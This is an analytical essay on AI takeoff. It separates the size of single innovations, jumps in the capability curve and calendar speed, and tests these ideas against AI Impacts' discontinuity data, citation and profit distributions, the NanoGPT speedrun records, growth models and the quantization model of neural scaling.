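# Lumpiness, continuity and speed in arguments about AI takeoff

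## Three different claims about AI progress

In discussions of the future of AI, "takeoff" means the transition from AI of roughly human ability, or AI that first transforms research and the economy, to AI far beyond human ability. Neither the start nor the end is precisely defined. Some writers date the start from when a machine can do what an ordinary person can do, others from when AI has visibly changed economic growth. People argue about takeoff because it affects how much warning governments would have, whether engineers could find the faults in one generation of systems before the next arrived, and whether one company or country could pull far ahead of the rest.

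Much of the argument about AI takeoff treats three claims as one: that single innovations are large, that the overall curve of AI ability jumps, and that progress is fast. For example, the sentence "somebody will find the key insight and AI will shoot past us overnight" contains all three. But the first claim is about the sizes of individual innovations, the second is about the shape of a curve, and the third is about calendar time, so evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

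### What each claim is about

An innovation is one separable improvement in method, design or hardware, and its size is the factor by which it multiplies performance on a stated measure. If the measure is results per unit of computation, a training method that reaches the same result with half the computation has size two. Progress is lumpy when a few large innovations supply most of the gain and granular when many small ones do. Because sizes multiply, logarithms are the fair way to divide the credit. If one innovation multiplies performance by ten and another by two, the total gain is twentyfold, and the tenfold innovation accounts for 77% of it. This calculation doesn't include dates, so lumpiness doesn't determine how quickly the gains arrive.

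The capability curve plots a stated measure of what the best available AI can do against time. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single step in that curve far above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for precedents, measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The group counts jumps of more than ten years as substantial and jumps of a hundred years or more as large.

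In the takeoff debate, "continuous" has to mean something closer to "in line with the past trend", which is how Matthew Barnett (2020) defined it in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. In mathematics, a curve without jumps is continuous, however steep it is. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* fairly criticizes the use of the mathematical term in this debate. An S-shaped curve is mathematically continuous but hard to extrapolate from its early part, while a regular staircase is easy to extend after a few steps even though it is discontinuous.

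That definition has its own problem, which Barnett recognized. Technology advanced much faster in the 1800s than in the 1700s, so a forecaster who extended the older trend without foreseeing the industrial revolution would have been badly wrong. Whether a record contains a jump depends partly on the curve one fits to it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. That record shows eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when compared with linear or exponential growth, but none when compared with a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising.

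Speed is the calendar time between two stated levels of capability. It depends on how steep the curve is and how far apart the levels are, though people tend to forget the distance. It does not depend on whether there is a jump. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, made a comparison to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is about as high as the points a millimetre away, but the slope is so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. Alexander was describing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is gradual, continuous and very fast. In this forecast, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within a year after that.

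### Two kinds of progress with the numbers filled in

Suppose that researchers find two improvements a day and that each raises performance by 1%. After a year, 730 improvements have multiplied performance by 1.01^730, or about 1,400. No single step is large enough for an outsider to notice. This progress is granular but also fast, with performance doubling every five weeks.

Progress can be both lumpy and slow. Suppose that one innovation arrives every 20 years and multiplies performance by ten. Each innovation would count as a breakthrough, but performance would grow by an average of only 12% a year. At that rate, a 1,400-fold gain takes about 63 years.

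If innovations arrive at an average rate of λ a year and have an average logarithmic size of s, the logarithm of performance grows by λ × s a year. For the stream of small improvements, that is 730 × 0.00995, or 7.26. For the rare breakthroughs, it is 0.05 × 2.30, or 0.115, which is 63 times less. Lumpiness concerns s and the spread of sizes around it, but speed depends on λ × s, so the size of innovations alone doesn't determine how fast performance grows.

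Even at the same average speed, lumpier progress is harder to forecast. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* models the rival pictures of AI progress as Poisson processes, in which events arrive at random around a fixed average rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the view that AI could improve abruptly, expects something like a low rate of large insights, while Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has argued the other side for years, expects a high rate of small ones. Both processes advance in steps if one looks closely enough. But with one breakthrough expected every 20 years, there is a 37% chance that a given 20-year stretch brings none and a 26% chance that it brings two or more. With 730 small improvements expected in a year, the actual number will nearly always be within 10% of that.

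By the AI Impacts method, the tenfold staircase contains no discontinuities if its steps come on schedule, although on a graph it seems to consist entirely of jumps. Each step delivers 20 years of average progress after a wait of 20 years, so the difference is zero. AI Impacts says explicitly that a century without progress, followed by all the expected progress at once, is not a discontinuity. A hundredfold step in the same series would be a discontinuity of 20 years, because it would bring 40 years of average progress after a wait of 20. The rule suits a forecaster who already knows the long-run average, but it is little help to someone who has seen 19 flat years and planned for a twentieth.

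### Jumps and changes of slope

People also use "discontinuity" for a sudden change in the rate of progress, which is different from a jump in level. Suppose a measure rises by 2 points a year. If it jumps by 100 points and then goes on rising by 2 a year, it stays 50 years ahead of the old trend. If instead its growth suddenly increases to 20 points a year, there is no immediate gain, but after one year the measure is nine years ahead of the old trend, and during the sixth year it passes the level it would have reached with the jump.

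History has examples of both sudden jumps and lasting increases in the pace of progress. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, by AI Impacts' estimate. The airspeed record set by the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, in 1956 was only 19 years ahead of the trend, but the average yearly gain rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour around that flight. Both kinds of change occurred with a superconducting material that physicists found in 1987. It put the highest temperature at which superconduction works 140 years ahead of the trend, and the pace of progress also rose around that time, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

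Sparse records can make faster progress look like a sudden jump. If the measure that went from 2 points a year to 20 had been recorded only every five years, the first entry after the change would show a gain of 100 points, or 50 years of progress at the old rate. The calculation would then give a jump of 45 years, even though the rate had only increased. AI Impacts uses judgment in these cases, and generally starts a new, faster trend after two surprising points in a row.

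Recent AI progress looks like a bend in the trend line. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that ability. After two years, the faster rate puts the best score 16 points above where the slower rate would have, a gap equal to less than three years of progress at the slower rate. This is a large change in pace, but far smaller than a ten-year jump. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures, while a single straight line best fitted the fourth. The fourth is weak evidence against an acceleration, because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models and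 tests systems under unusually tight limits, with five attempts and no outside tools.

### The eight combinations

Three yes-or-no claims can combine in eight ways. The table's baseline is a world in which innovations arrive one at a time, at an ordinary pace, and each takes full effect at once. A "special mechanism" is anything we have to add to that baseline to get a given combination.

| Innovations | Curve | Takeoff | Special mechanism needed? |
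|---|---|---|---|
| Granular | Continuous | Slow | No |
| Granular | Continuous | Fast | Yes: small gains must come very often |
| Granular | Jump | Slow | Yes: small gains must build up and take effect together |
| Granular | Jump | Fast | Yes: the same build-up, with a very large release or very frequent gains |
| Lumpy | Continuous | Slow | Yes: large gains must spread out over time or come on schedule |
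| Lumpy | Continuous | Fast | Yes: the same spreading, with large gains in quick succession |
| Lumpy | Jump | Slow | No, if each jump covers a small part of the distance |
| Lumpy | Jump | Fast | No, if one jump covers most of the distance |

None of the eight combinations is contradictory. The two that people most readily picture, small steps on a gentle slope and one giant leap, are among the three that need no added mechanism to explain them, which may be why people so often link the claims in conversation. The other five do need a mechanism, and the candidates are familiar. One is a research feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. This could make small gains come very often.

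A jump that covers the whole distance between two levels makes the passage between them short, which is the one strict implication in the table. But a jump measured in years is relative to the old rate of progress, so if that rate was low, a jump of many years may cover little of the distance. If a measure has been growing by 1% a year, a 100-year jump multiplies it by 2.7. If the passage to far-superhuman ability requires a thousandfold gain on that measure, this "large" discontinuity covers about a seventh of the way on a logarithmic scale.

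### What "slow" and "fast" takeoff have meant

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by clock time in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Barnett's summary, Bostrom measured the time from the first system of roughly human level to one vastly more capable than all of humanity together. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the chapter. These categories depend only on the total time, so a three-year takeoff is moderate whether ability climbs evenly throughout or stands still for 35 months and leaps in the last one.

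Christiano used the same words in a different sense. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. The four-year period has to end first because, in a growing economy, every one-year doubling lies inside some four-year period in which output at least doubles. Without that condition, every takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow. Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense includes a four-year doubling, which means growth of 19% a year. That is about six times as fast as growth of 3% a year, at which doubling takes 23 years.

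A calculation in the discussion of *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows how short a slow takeoff can be under this definition. Suppose total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before the start of that year, AI was producing about 1% of what humans produced. Over those four years, total output grows by a factor of 1.98 if human output stays constant, and more than doubles if human output grows by even 1% a year. The takeoff then counts as slow because output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, although AI's share of total output rises from about 1% to 75% in five years. Bostrom would classify a five-year takeoff as moderate.

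Christiano's abstract also contrasts "a breakthrough within a small group" with a continuous acceleration spread across many. This contrast combines the size of innovations and the shape of the curve with one developer's lead over the others. Readers ran separate claims together in other people's positions too. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project would outrun the world, and readers called his view "slow", even though, as Barnett points out, Hanson thought AI might make the economy double within months.

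Raymond Arnold (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objected that "slow" had come to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner in calendar time. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps with AI research all the way along, whereas in a sharp one it gives no serious help until near the end. Suppose that superintelligence is 20 years of research away at today's pace. If AI tools double the pace of research every three years, the work is finished in seven and a half years. If they do nothing for 19 years and then speed up the final year's work fiftyfold, takeoff lasts a week but begins more than a decade after the smooth one would have ended. Arnold held only weakly that a smooth takeoff would arrive sooner, but "faster" is ambiguous whether or not it would. The word can refer to the length of takeoff or to the date at which it ends,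 and a shorter takeoff can end later. Arnold proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Arnold thought the term had wasted a great deal of time and would confuse policymakers, but clearer definitions would probably settle only part of the disagreement about takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion about when human-level AI will arrive. It attributed some of the disagreement to differing definitions, but concluded that a substantial part remains when people share definitions and data.

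Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was unhappy with Arnold's replacement too, because "smooth" and "sharp" leave out what Greenblatt cared about most, the time between the first AI that is transformatively useful and AI that is superhuman across the board. Greenblatt listed that duration, the smoothness of progress and its predictability as separate properties. In Greenblatt's example, training larger models is enough to reach superintelligence, which takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, and the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33. Developers who expand their computing at a steady pace might cross that gap in a year. Progress is smooth throughout, but takeoff is short because the two levels are close together, and it may still be a long time before it starts. Predictability is also separate from smoothness, since a stream of small innovations can speed up or stop without warning.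 However, Greenblatt's "smoothness" still combines two claims, that there are no few dominant innovations and that there are no sudden changes as models grow, and a field could have either without the other.

These distinctions matter for planning. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (2020) observes that a slow, continuous takeoff might raise the least alarm, because people would get used to each change, whereas a jump would get everyone's attention, possibly too late. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that many at the company regard an early start and a slow takeoff as the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 attempt to state the case for that view, adds the word "continuous" on the guess that Altman meant it. Of the benefits it lists, time for institutions to respond comes from a long takeoff, while the chance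 to use one generation of AI to help make the next one safe comes from small gaps between generations, and remains even if takeoff is relatively fast. A regulator who needs two years to write a rule gains little from a continuous takeoff that lasts six months, and a laboratory that relies on its last model to check its next one is at risk if a ten-year takeoff includes one enormous jump.

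## How large single innovations are

Measuring how lumpy a field is requires a list of its innovations and the size of each. The simplest summary is the share of the total gain that comes from the largest few. If 100 innovations contribute equally, the largest ten supply 10% of the total. If the largest ten supply 90%, the other 90 add little. For quantities that add up, such as profits or citations, the shares are calculated from the amounts themselves, not their logarithms.

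A second summary, the tail exponent, describes how quickly innovations become rarer as size increases. If sizes follow a power law with exponent α, doubling the size threshold divides the number of innovations above it by 2^α. When α is above 1, the largest fraction p of innovations holds p^(1−1/α) of the total. The top tenth therefore holds 32% of the total when α is 2, 46% when it is 1.5, and 81% when it is 1.1. When α is 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, and the single largest innovation can make up a sizeable part of the total however long the list grows. Another common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. A larger variance of the logarithms means more concentration at the top.

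### Hanson's claim and the citation test

Robin Hanson doubts that one AI project will outrun the world, largely because he thinks innovation comes mostly in small steps. In a blog post, he pointed to a large research literature according to which "usually most of the value in innovation is found in many small innovations". He allowed exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but saw no sign that computer science was one of them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he gave the example of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. Its speed or efficiency rises a little unevenly, but the biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total improvement.

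Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI is lumpier than this. AlphaGo Zero was a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games and surpassed the earlier programs that had. Hanson answered that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the distribution of earthquakes, though two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. His answer is sound as far as it goes. Any heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces a very large event, so we can't tell from one such event whether the tail is heavier than usual. We would need the whole list of advances, or at least a fair sample of it.

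Hanson proposed using citations to compare the sizes of innovations, since bigger advances attract more citations. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, even just in the last five years, a few of its papers should have an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected they would not, but gave no figures for machine learning.

The expectation relied on a regularity that Hanson took from an article in *Science*. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano had reported it ten years earlier in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008). They counted citations to articles from 1999 in 14 journal categories. Aerospace engineering papers averaged 5.65 citations and developmental biology papers 38.67, and papers with 100 citations were about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when Radicchi and colleagues divided each count by the average for its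 field and year, the 14 distributions nearly coincided. So did the distributions for 1990, 1999 and 2004 in the three fields where they compared years. A single lognormal curve with a variance of 1.3 fitted them all fairly well.

With that variance, the top 10% of papers receive 44% of the citations and the top 1% receive 12%. This is lumpy compared with what someone would see if papers mattered about equally, since 13% of the papers collect half of the citations. In the interview, Hanson called it "not that lumpy", because the few most-cited papers have a fairly small fraction of the total. The most-cited developmental biology paper of 1999, for example, had 520 citations, only 0.45% of the citations to that year's papers in the field. Both descriptions are accurate. If every field has the same curve, then the curve is ordinary, and a few celebrated papers in machine learning are no more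 a reason to expect strange behaviour from the field than a few in haematology.

The curves do not coincide as closely as Hanson suggested. Even among the 14 fields, the fitted variance ranged from 1.0 to 1.8, which implies that the top tenth of papers received 39% to 52% of citations. The only computer science category among them was cybernetics, with 704 papers. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the comparison with 184 fields and about 750,000 articles. If the rescaled curves were the same everywhere, about 10% of each field's articles would belong to the top 10% overall. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, whereas chance alone would produce about 13 such fields. For example, it was 7% in crystallography and 14% in the materials science of paper and wood.

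Some of this variation came from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. When Waltman and colleagues left them out too, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with 14 expected by chance. But the fields that stood out in 1999 had tended to stand out in 1994 as well, so the differences were partly systematic. The differences were also much larger when Waltman and colleagues counted citations over three years instead of ten. This complicates Hanson's test, because the latest machine learning papers can only be examined over a short period.

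In a note added to the post, Hanson raised a more basic difficulty, which is that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size. The best advance of the year might be worth twice as much as the tenth-best in one field and a thousand times as much in another. If citations fall with rank in the same way in both fields, the two citation curves will be identical and the test won't detect the difference. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence, and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields before believing it.

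It may be less of a coincidence than Hanson thought. The *Science* article describes a model in which papers that already have many citations attract more, and citation habits shared by all academics could produce the same curve even if the underlying sizes were very different. The model also gives each paper its own appeal to researchers, so citations may still partly reflect size. In the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader suggested that the curve is so consistent because academia produces nearly all citations, and added that companies keep their most important work secret. Hanson replied that published results are the right place to look because people who call recent progress lumpy point to them. His reply answers the point about secrecy but doesn't address academics' shared citation habits.

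### Patents and profits

In another note, Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant. Scherer and Harhoff (2000) found in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that the top 10% of their samples captured 48% to 93% of the total returns. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) explain in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* that they had spent two years assembling new data on the profits from inventions and high-technology start-ups.

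The lower figure is close to the 44% for citations. At the upper figure, 90% of the innovations produced 7% of the returns, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most of the value lies in many small advances. If returns followed a power law across their whole range, the two figures would imply tail exponents of about 1.5 and 1.03. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that a technology programme with many failures may still be a good one, and that even a large portfolio of projects can't average out the effects of luck.

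Profit concentration varied widely between samples, while citation concentration varies much less between fields. This also gives some support to the idea that citations track rank, but the evidence is weak. The samples may differ in kind as well as in field, and profit is a poor measure of technical size. A slight improvement to a best-selling drug can earn more than a major improvement to an instrument that 50 laboratories use.

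### A training contest with about 80 records

In AI, a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun measures the size of each improvement. Contributors compete to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its error in predicting web text falls to a fixed target. The model has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. *modded-nanogpt* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) contains the code and time for each record. Training took 45 minutes at the start, in May 2024. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds from May 2026. In two years, about 80 records had made training 33 times as fast.

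The five largest steps all came in the first six months:

| Record | Date | Changes | Minutes before and after | Speed-up | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | October 2024 | Padded embeddings, a new activation function and two other changes | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 | 11% |
| 2 | June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 | 10% |
| 12 | November 2024 | A faster attention tool, with longer stretches of text | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 | 10% |
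| 9 | November 2024 | Extra skip connections and two other changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 | 8% |
| 3 | October 2024 | The Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 | 7% |

These five steps made training five times as fast and account for 46% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If all the steps had been equal, they would have supplied about 6%. The other 75 or so increased speed by an average of 2.5% each and supplied slightly more than half of the gain. This puts the speedrun just on the granular side, but a small change in the figures would put it on the lumpy side. The top eight records, a tenth of the total, supplied about 56% of the gain. That is somewhat more than the top tenth of papers' share of citations, and towards the low end of the range for profits. The comparison is rough, because the speedrun shares are calculated from logarithms and the others from amounts, but it doesn't suggest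 that this area of AI research is exceptionally lumpy.

The tail exponent is less informative here. A standard way to estimate it is to divide each of the largest items by a cut-off, average the logarithms of the results, and take the reciprocal. For the ten largest steps this gives about 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.4. That is too imprecise to distinguish an exponent of 0.9, at which one future record might outweigh all the others combined, from an exponent of 1.5, at which that would be very unlikely. The three largest steps are also nearly the same size, which is unusual for a very heavy tail.

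How lumpy progress looks also depends on when one stops counting. The same five steps made up 59% of the logarithmic gain by January 2025 but 54% by October 2025, because small improvements kept adding to the total. If the contest had ended after its first year, its progress would have looked lumpy.

Part of the early concentration arose because the starting program lacked techniques that leading laboratories already used, and contributors were adding them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI model. Apart from Muon, the core idea of each of the first 20 came from existing research. A third of the later records were original inventions, but their gains were small. The overall speed-up therefore reflects the starting program as much as the innovations. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle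 and Hutter, 2026) reports an 81-fold speed-up, from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, in a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data, but this does not show that the innovations there were larger.

METR also found that an idea's cleverness was a poor guide to its effect. Ideas that it rated shallow or moderate made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31 times at that point, which is 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Record 12, for example, consisted mostly of switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated, newly released software tool that somebody else had built.

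The list also leaves out every idea that failed. djdumpling and two classmates tried a couple of dozen changes to the program, and only one produced a record, by 0.6 seconds. Counting failures would make the gains far more concentrated. If nine ideas fail for each one that works, the top tenth necessarily supplies all of the gain. Uncited papers raise the same problem in the citation data. The list also omits improvements too small to distinguish from the chance variation in training times and results between runs. Changes to the rules and software raised the time of record 21 from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes without any change in the method, and that 2.8% difference is larger than the typical improvement from a record since then.

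### What counts as one innovation

Record 5, the largest step in the speedrun, combines four changes. If its gain were split evenly among them, each would be an improvement of about 10%, and Muon might be a better candidate for the largest innovation. Muon is an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Record 3 introduced it, record 4 improved it, and record 6 spread its computations over the eight chips. Counted as one innovation, these three steps made training 1.63 times as fast, a larger gain than any single record, and account for 14% of the whole gain.

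Single innovations are also hard to measure among the small records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks a run of records from 2025 into 16 changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds. One of them, an attention window that changes size during training, took four submissions to develop, one of which also included parts of two other changes. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, reports a saving of 5.6 seconds, of which 5.1 came from a new way of representing pairs of words and 0.5 from fixing a mistake in an earlier record. Without that mistake, the earlier record would have saved another half second.

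The speedrun's second track, for a model with 350 million parameters, is the clearest case. The time started at 5.8 hours and fell to 29.3 minutes with the next record, in January 2025, when Keller Jordan scaled up the program that contestants had spent eight months improving on the smaller track. By April 2025 the time was down to 24.5 minutes. Jordan's record was one of seven but supplied 93% of the logarithmic gain, though it consisted largely of improvements that had arrived in about 20 steps on the smaller track. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, takes the second track's many modest records and few big ones as support for the view that a few great algorithms drive efficiency. But the biggest gain isn't evidence for that view, because it combines many smaller ones.

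Even when people agree on which innovations to count, the size of each may depend on the order in which they are added. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of several well-known improvements to language models by changing one component at a time and recording how much computation the model needed to reach the same score. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but using all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the actual gain was a third smaller than predicted, because some of the improvements had overlapping effects. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the actual gain among them.

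Whether an innovation counts as large can also depend on how size is defined. One of Hanson's readers objected that AI differs from other fields because a small improvement could start a process of self-improvement and grow into the largest improvement ever. A reply in the same discussion was that advances which allow more self-improvement are simply larger lumps. If an innovation's size includes everything it later makes possible, then any change that starts a research feedback loop is enormous, even a one-line fix, and "lumpy" means little more than "consequential". If size means only the direct effect on a stated measure, an innovation can be small even when its later consequences are large.

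### The same innovation at different scales

The speedrun tests every idea on a small model, and some ideas help more on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measure an innovation's size as a function of the computation available. If the old method needs an amount C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's gain at that scale. For most of the improvements they tested, f seemed constant across the scales they tried. Most of these reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

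The switch from LSTMs to Transformers brought a large gain in efficiency, which grew with scale. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that works through a text one word at a time. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is the design on which most current language models are based. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target score, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. A second innovation, a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, added a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two innovations supplied 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for between 2012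 and 2023.

By that measure AI progress has been very lumpy, but the evidence has weaknesses. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the older rule for dividing their budgets until the better one appeared, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models. An earlier estimate put the total gain higher, at 22,000-fold. If that is right and small innovations account for the difference, the share of the two large ones falls to about 72%.

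The speedrun provides little evidence about innovations like these, because every entry starts from a Transformer and, as Gundlach notes, none of its improvements clearly becomes more valuable with scale. Some do carry over to larger models. Jordan and colleagues used the October 2024 program to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for the standard version. By then the small model was training about three and a half times as fast as at the start, so most of the gain remained when the model was twelve times as large. METR points out that two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since used Muon. The programmer Andrej Karpathy says many of the improvements in nanochat, a program that now trains a model to GPT-2's level for about $73, came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison 2026).

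The speedrun is a fair sample of routine improvements to an established design, and no single step dominates among those. It doesn't include the introduction of a new design. The value of a new design can also emerge gradually. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage grew more than fourfold in the six years after its invention, as developers' computing budgets rose.

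## How large innovations can add up to a smooth curve

A field can depend on large innovations and still have a smooth capability curve. Large gains average out over time if they come often, and across tasks if each gain affects only a few of them. Gradual adoption smooths the curve further. But averaging across tasks works less well for AI, because its most important methods tend to improve many tasks at once.

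### Averaging over time

Suppose a field averages n innovations over some period, all of equal size and arriving independently at random. The actual number has a standard deviation of √n, so the gain in the logarithm of capability typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of about 1/√n. If the field averages four innovations a year, this fraction is 50% over one year and 10% over 25 years, when the average total is 100 innovations. No innovation arrives in 72% of months. A monthly chart of capability would look like a staircase, but a logarithmic chart of the whole 25 years would look nearly straight.

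These percentages are the same whether each innovation doubles performance or improves it by 1%, but they depend on how much the sizes vary. If c is the standard deviation of the logarithmic sizes divided by their average, the fraction becomes √((1 + c²)/n). When c is 1, a field needs twice as many innovations to be as smooth as one whose innovations are all the same size.

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of average progress, so frequent innovation also limits their size. If λ innovations arrive in an average year, an innovation of average size is worth 1/λ years of progress, however large that average is. If four innovations arrive each year and each doubles performance, each is worth only three months of progress, although performance grows sixteenfold a year. A single innovation worth ten years of progress would have to equal 40 doublings, multiplying performance by about a trillion.

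### Averaging across components

Many measures of AI ability combine results from different tasks. Suppose an index is the geometric mean of performance on N components, and each component doubles independently at random times, once a year on average. The index then gains an average of one doubling a year, with a standard deviation of 1/√N doublings. With one component, the standard deviation is 1, and the index doesn't move in 37% of years. With 100 components, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the index grows by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.3 in about 95% of years.

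Each innovation in this example doubles performance on one of the 100 components, which raises the index by only 0.7%. The same innovations would all look like breakthroughs to specialists in the components they improve, but like granular progress to someone who followed the index.

The result also depends on averaging logarithms. If an index averages raw scores instead, the components that happen to have doubled most often come to dominate it, and it behaves as though it had far fewer components.

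### Quality ladders

Economists have built a theory of growth on this kind of averaging. *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) models an economy with a continuum of products, each with its own quality ladder. Every new generation of a product is better than the last by the same factor, q. Companies race to bring out the next generation, and a given amount of research has a fixed chance of success in each short interval of time. Each product's quality therefore stays the same for a random period and then jumps, and products keep changing places in the quality ranking.

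The economy as a whole grows at a constant rate because the model has infinitely many products, so the fraction that improves each year is always exactly what one would expect. A real economy has finitely many products, so its growth would vary a little. If a fraction i of products improves each year, and each new generation is q times as good as the last, the logarithm of total consumption rises by i × ln q a year. For example, if each generation is 25% better and each product improves once in five years on average, growth is 0.2 × 0.223, or 4.5% a year.

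Larger innovations make this economy grow faster, because each success adds more and higher profits draw more people into research. But in this model the growth curve stays just as smooth.

In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990), by contrast, one successful project improves every product at once. The logarithm of national output then follows a random walk with drift, so it rises on average but each year's luck has a permanent effect. With the same numbers as before, output does not grow in 82% of years and rises by 25% or more in the others. Growth still averages 4.5%, but its standard deviation is 10 percentage points.

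The two examples have equally large and frequent innovations and differ only in breadth, the number of products that one innovation improves. Breadth also affects who gets ahead. Grossman and Helpman objected that an innovator who improves everything would gain monopoly power in every industry, and that Aghion and Howitt had to appeal to antitrust law to prevent this. In the quality-ladder model, by contrast, a successful company is one step ahead in one product.

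### Skills that a network learns all at once

Similar averaging may occur inside a single neural network. As developers train larger language models on more text, the models' average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), called the loss, falls along a smooth power law. But some abilities appear quite suddenly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*.

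"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that prediction requires a very large number of separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. It also assumes that some skills are useful more often than others, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Its last assumption is that these frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th most useful skill helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(1+β).

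If each prediction depends on at most one skill and every skill reduces the loss equally when it applies, the avoidable loss remaining after n skills is proportional to the total frequency of the skills the network still lacks. That total is roughly proportional to n^−β, which is a smooth power law. The next skill removes about β/n of what remains. When β is 0.4, the first skill removes about a third of the avoidable loss, but the thousandth removes only 0.04% of what is left by then. The network learns the thousandth skill all at once, but the drop is too small to see on a chart of average loss.

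Michaud and colleagues relate skills to model size by assuming that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. Loss then falls as the number of parameters raised to the power −β. If a network also needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, rarer skills require more data, and loss falls as the amount of data raised to the power −β/(1+β). For a β of 0.4, the exponents are −0.4 for parameters and −0.29 for data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea to the case where parameters and unique data jointly limit the number of skills.

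Michaud and colleagues tested the explanation on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to decide whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law with β set to 0.4. Small networks solved only the most common subtasks, and larger ones solved more. Performance on each subtask changed abruptly at a certain amount of data or number of parameters, but the average loss fell approximately as the predicted power law.

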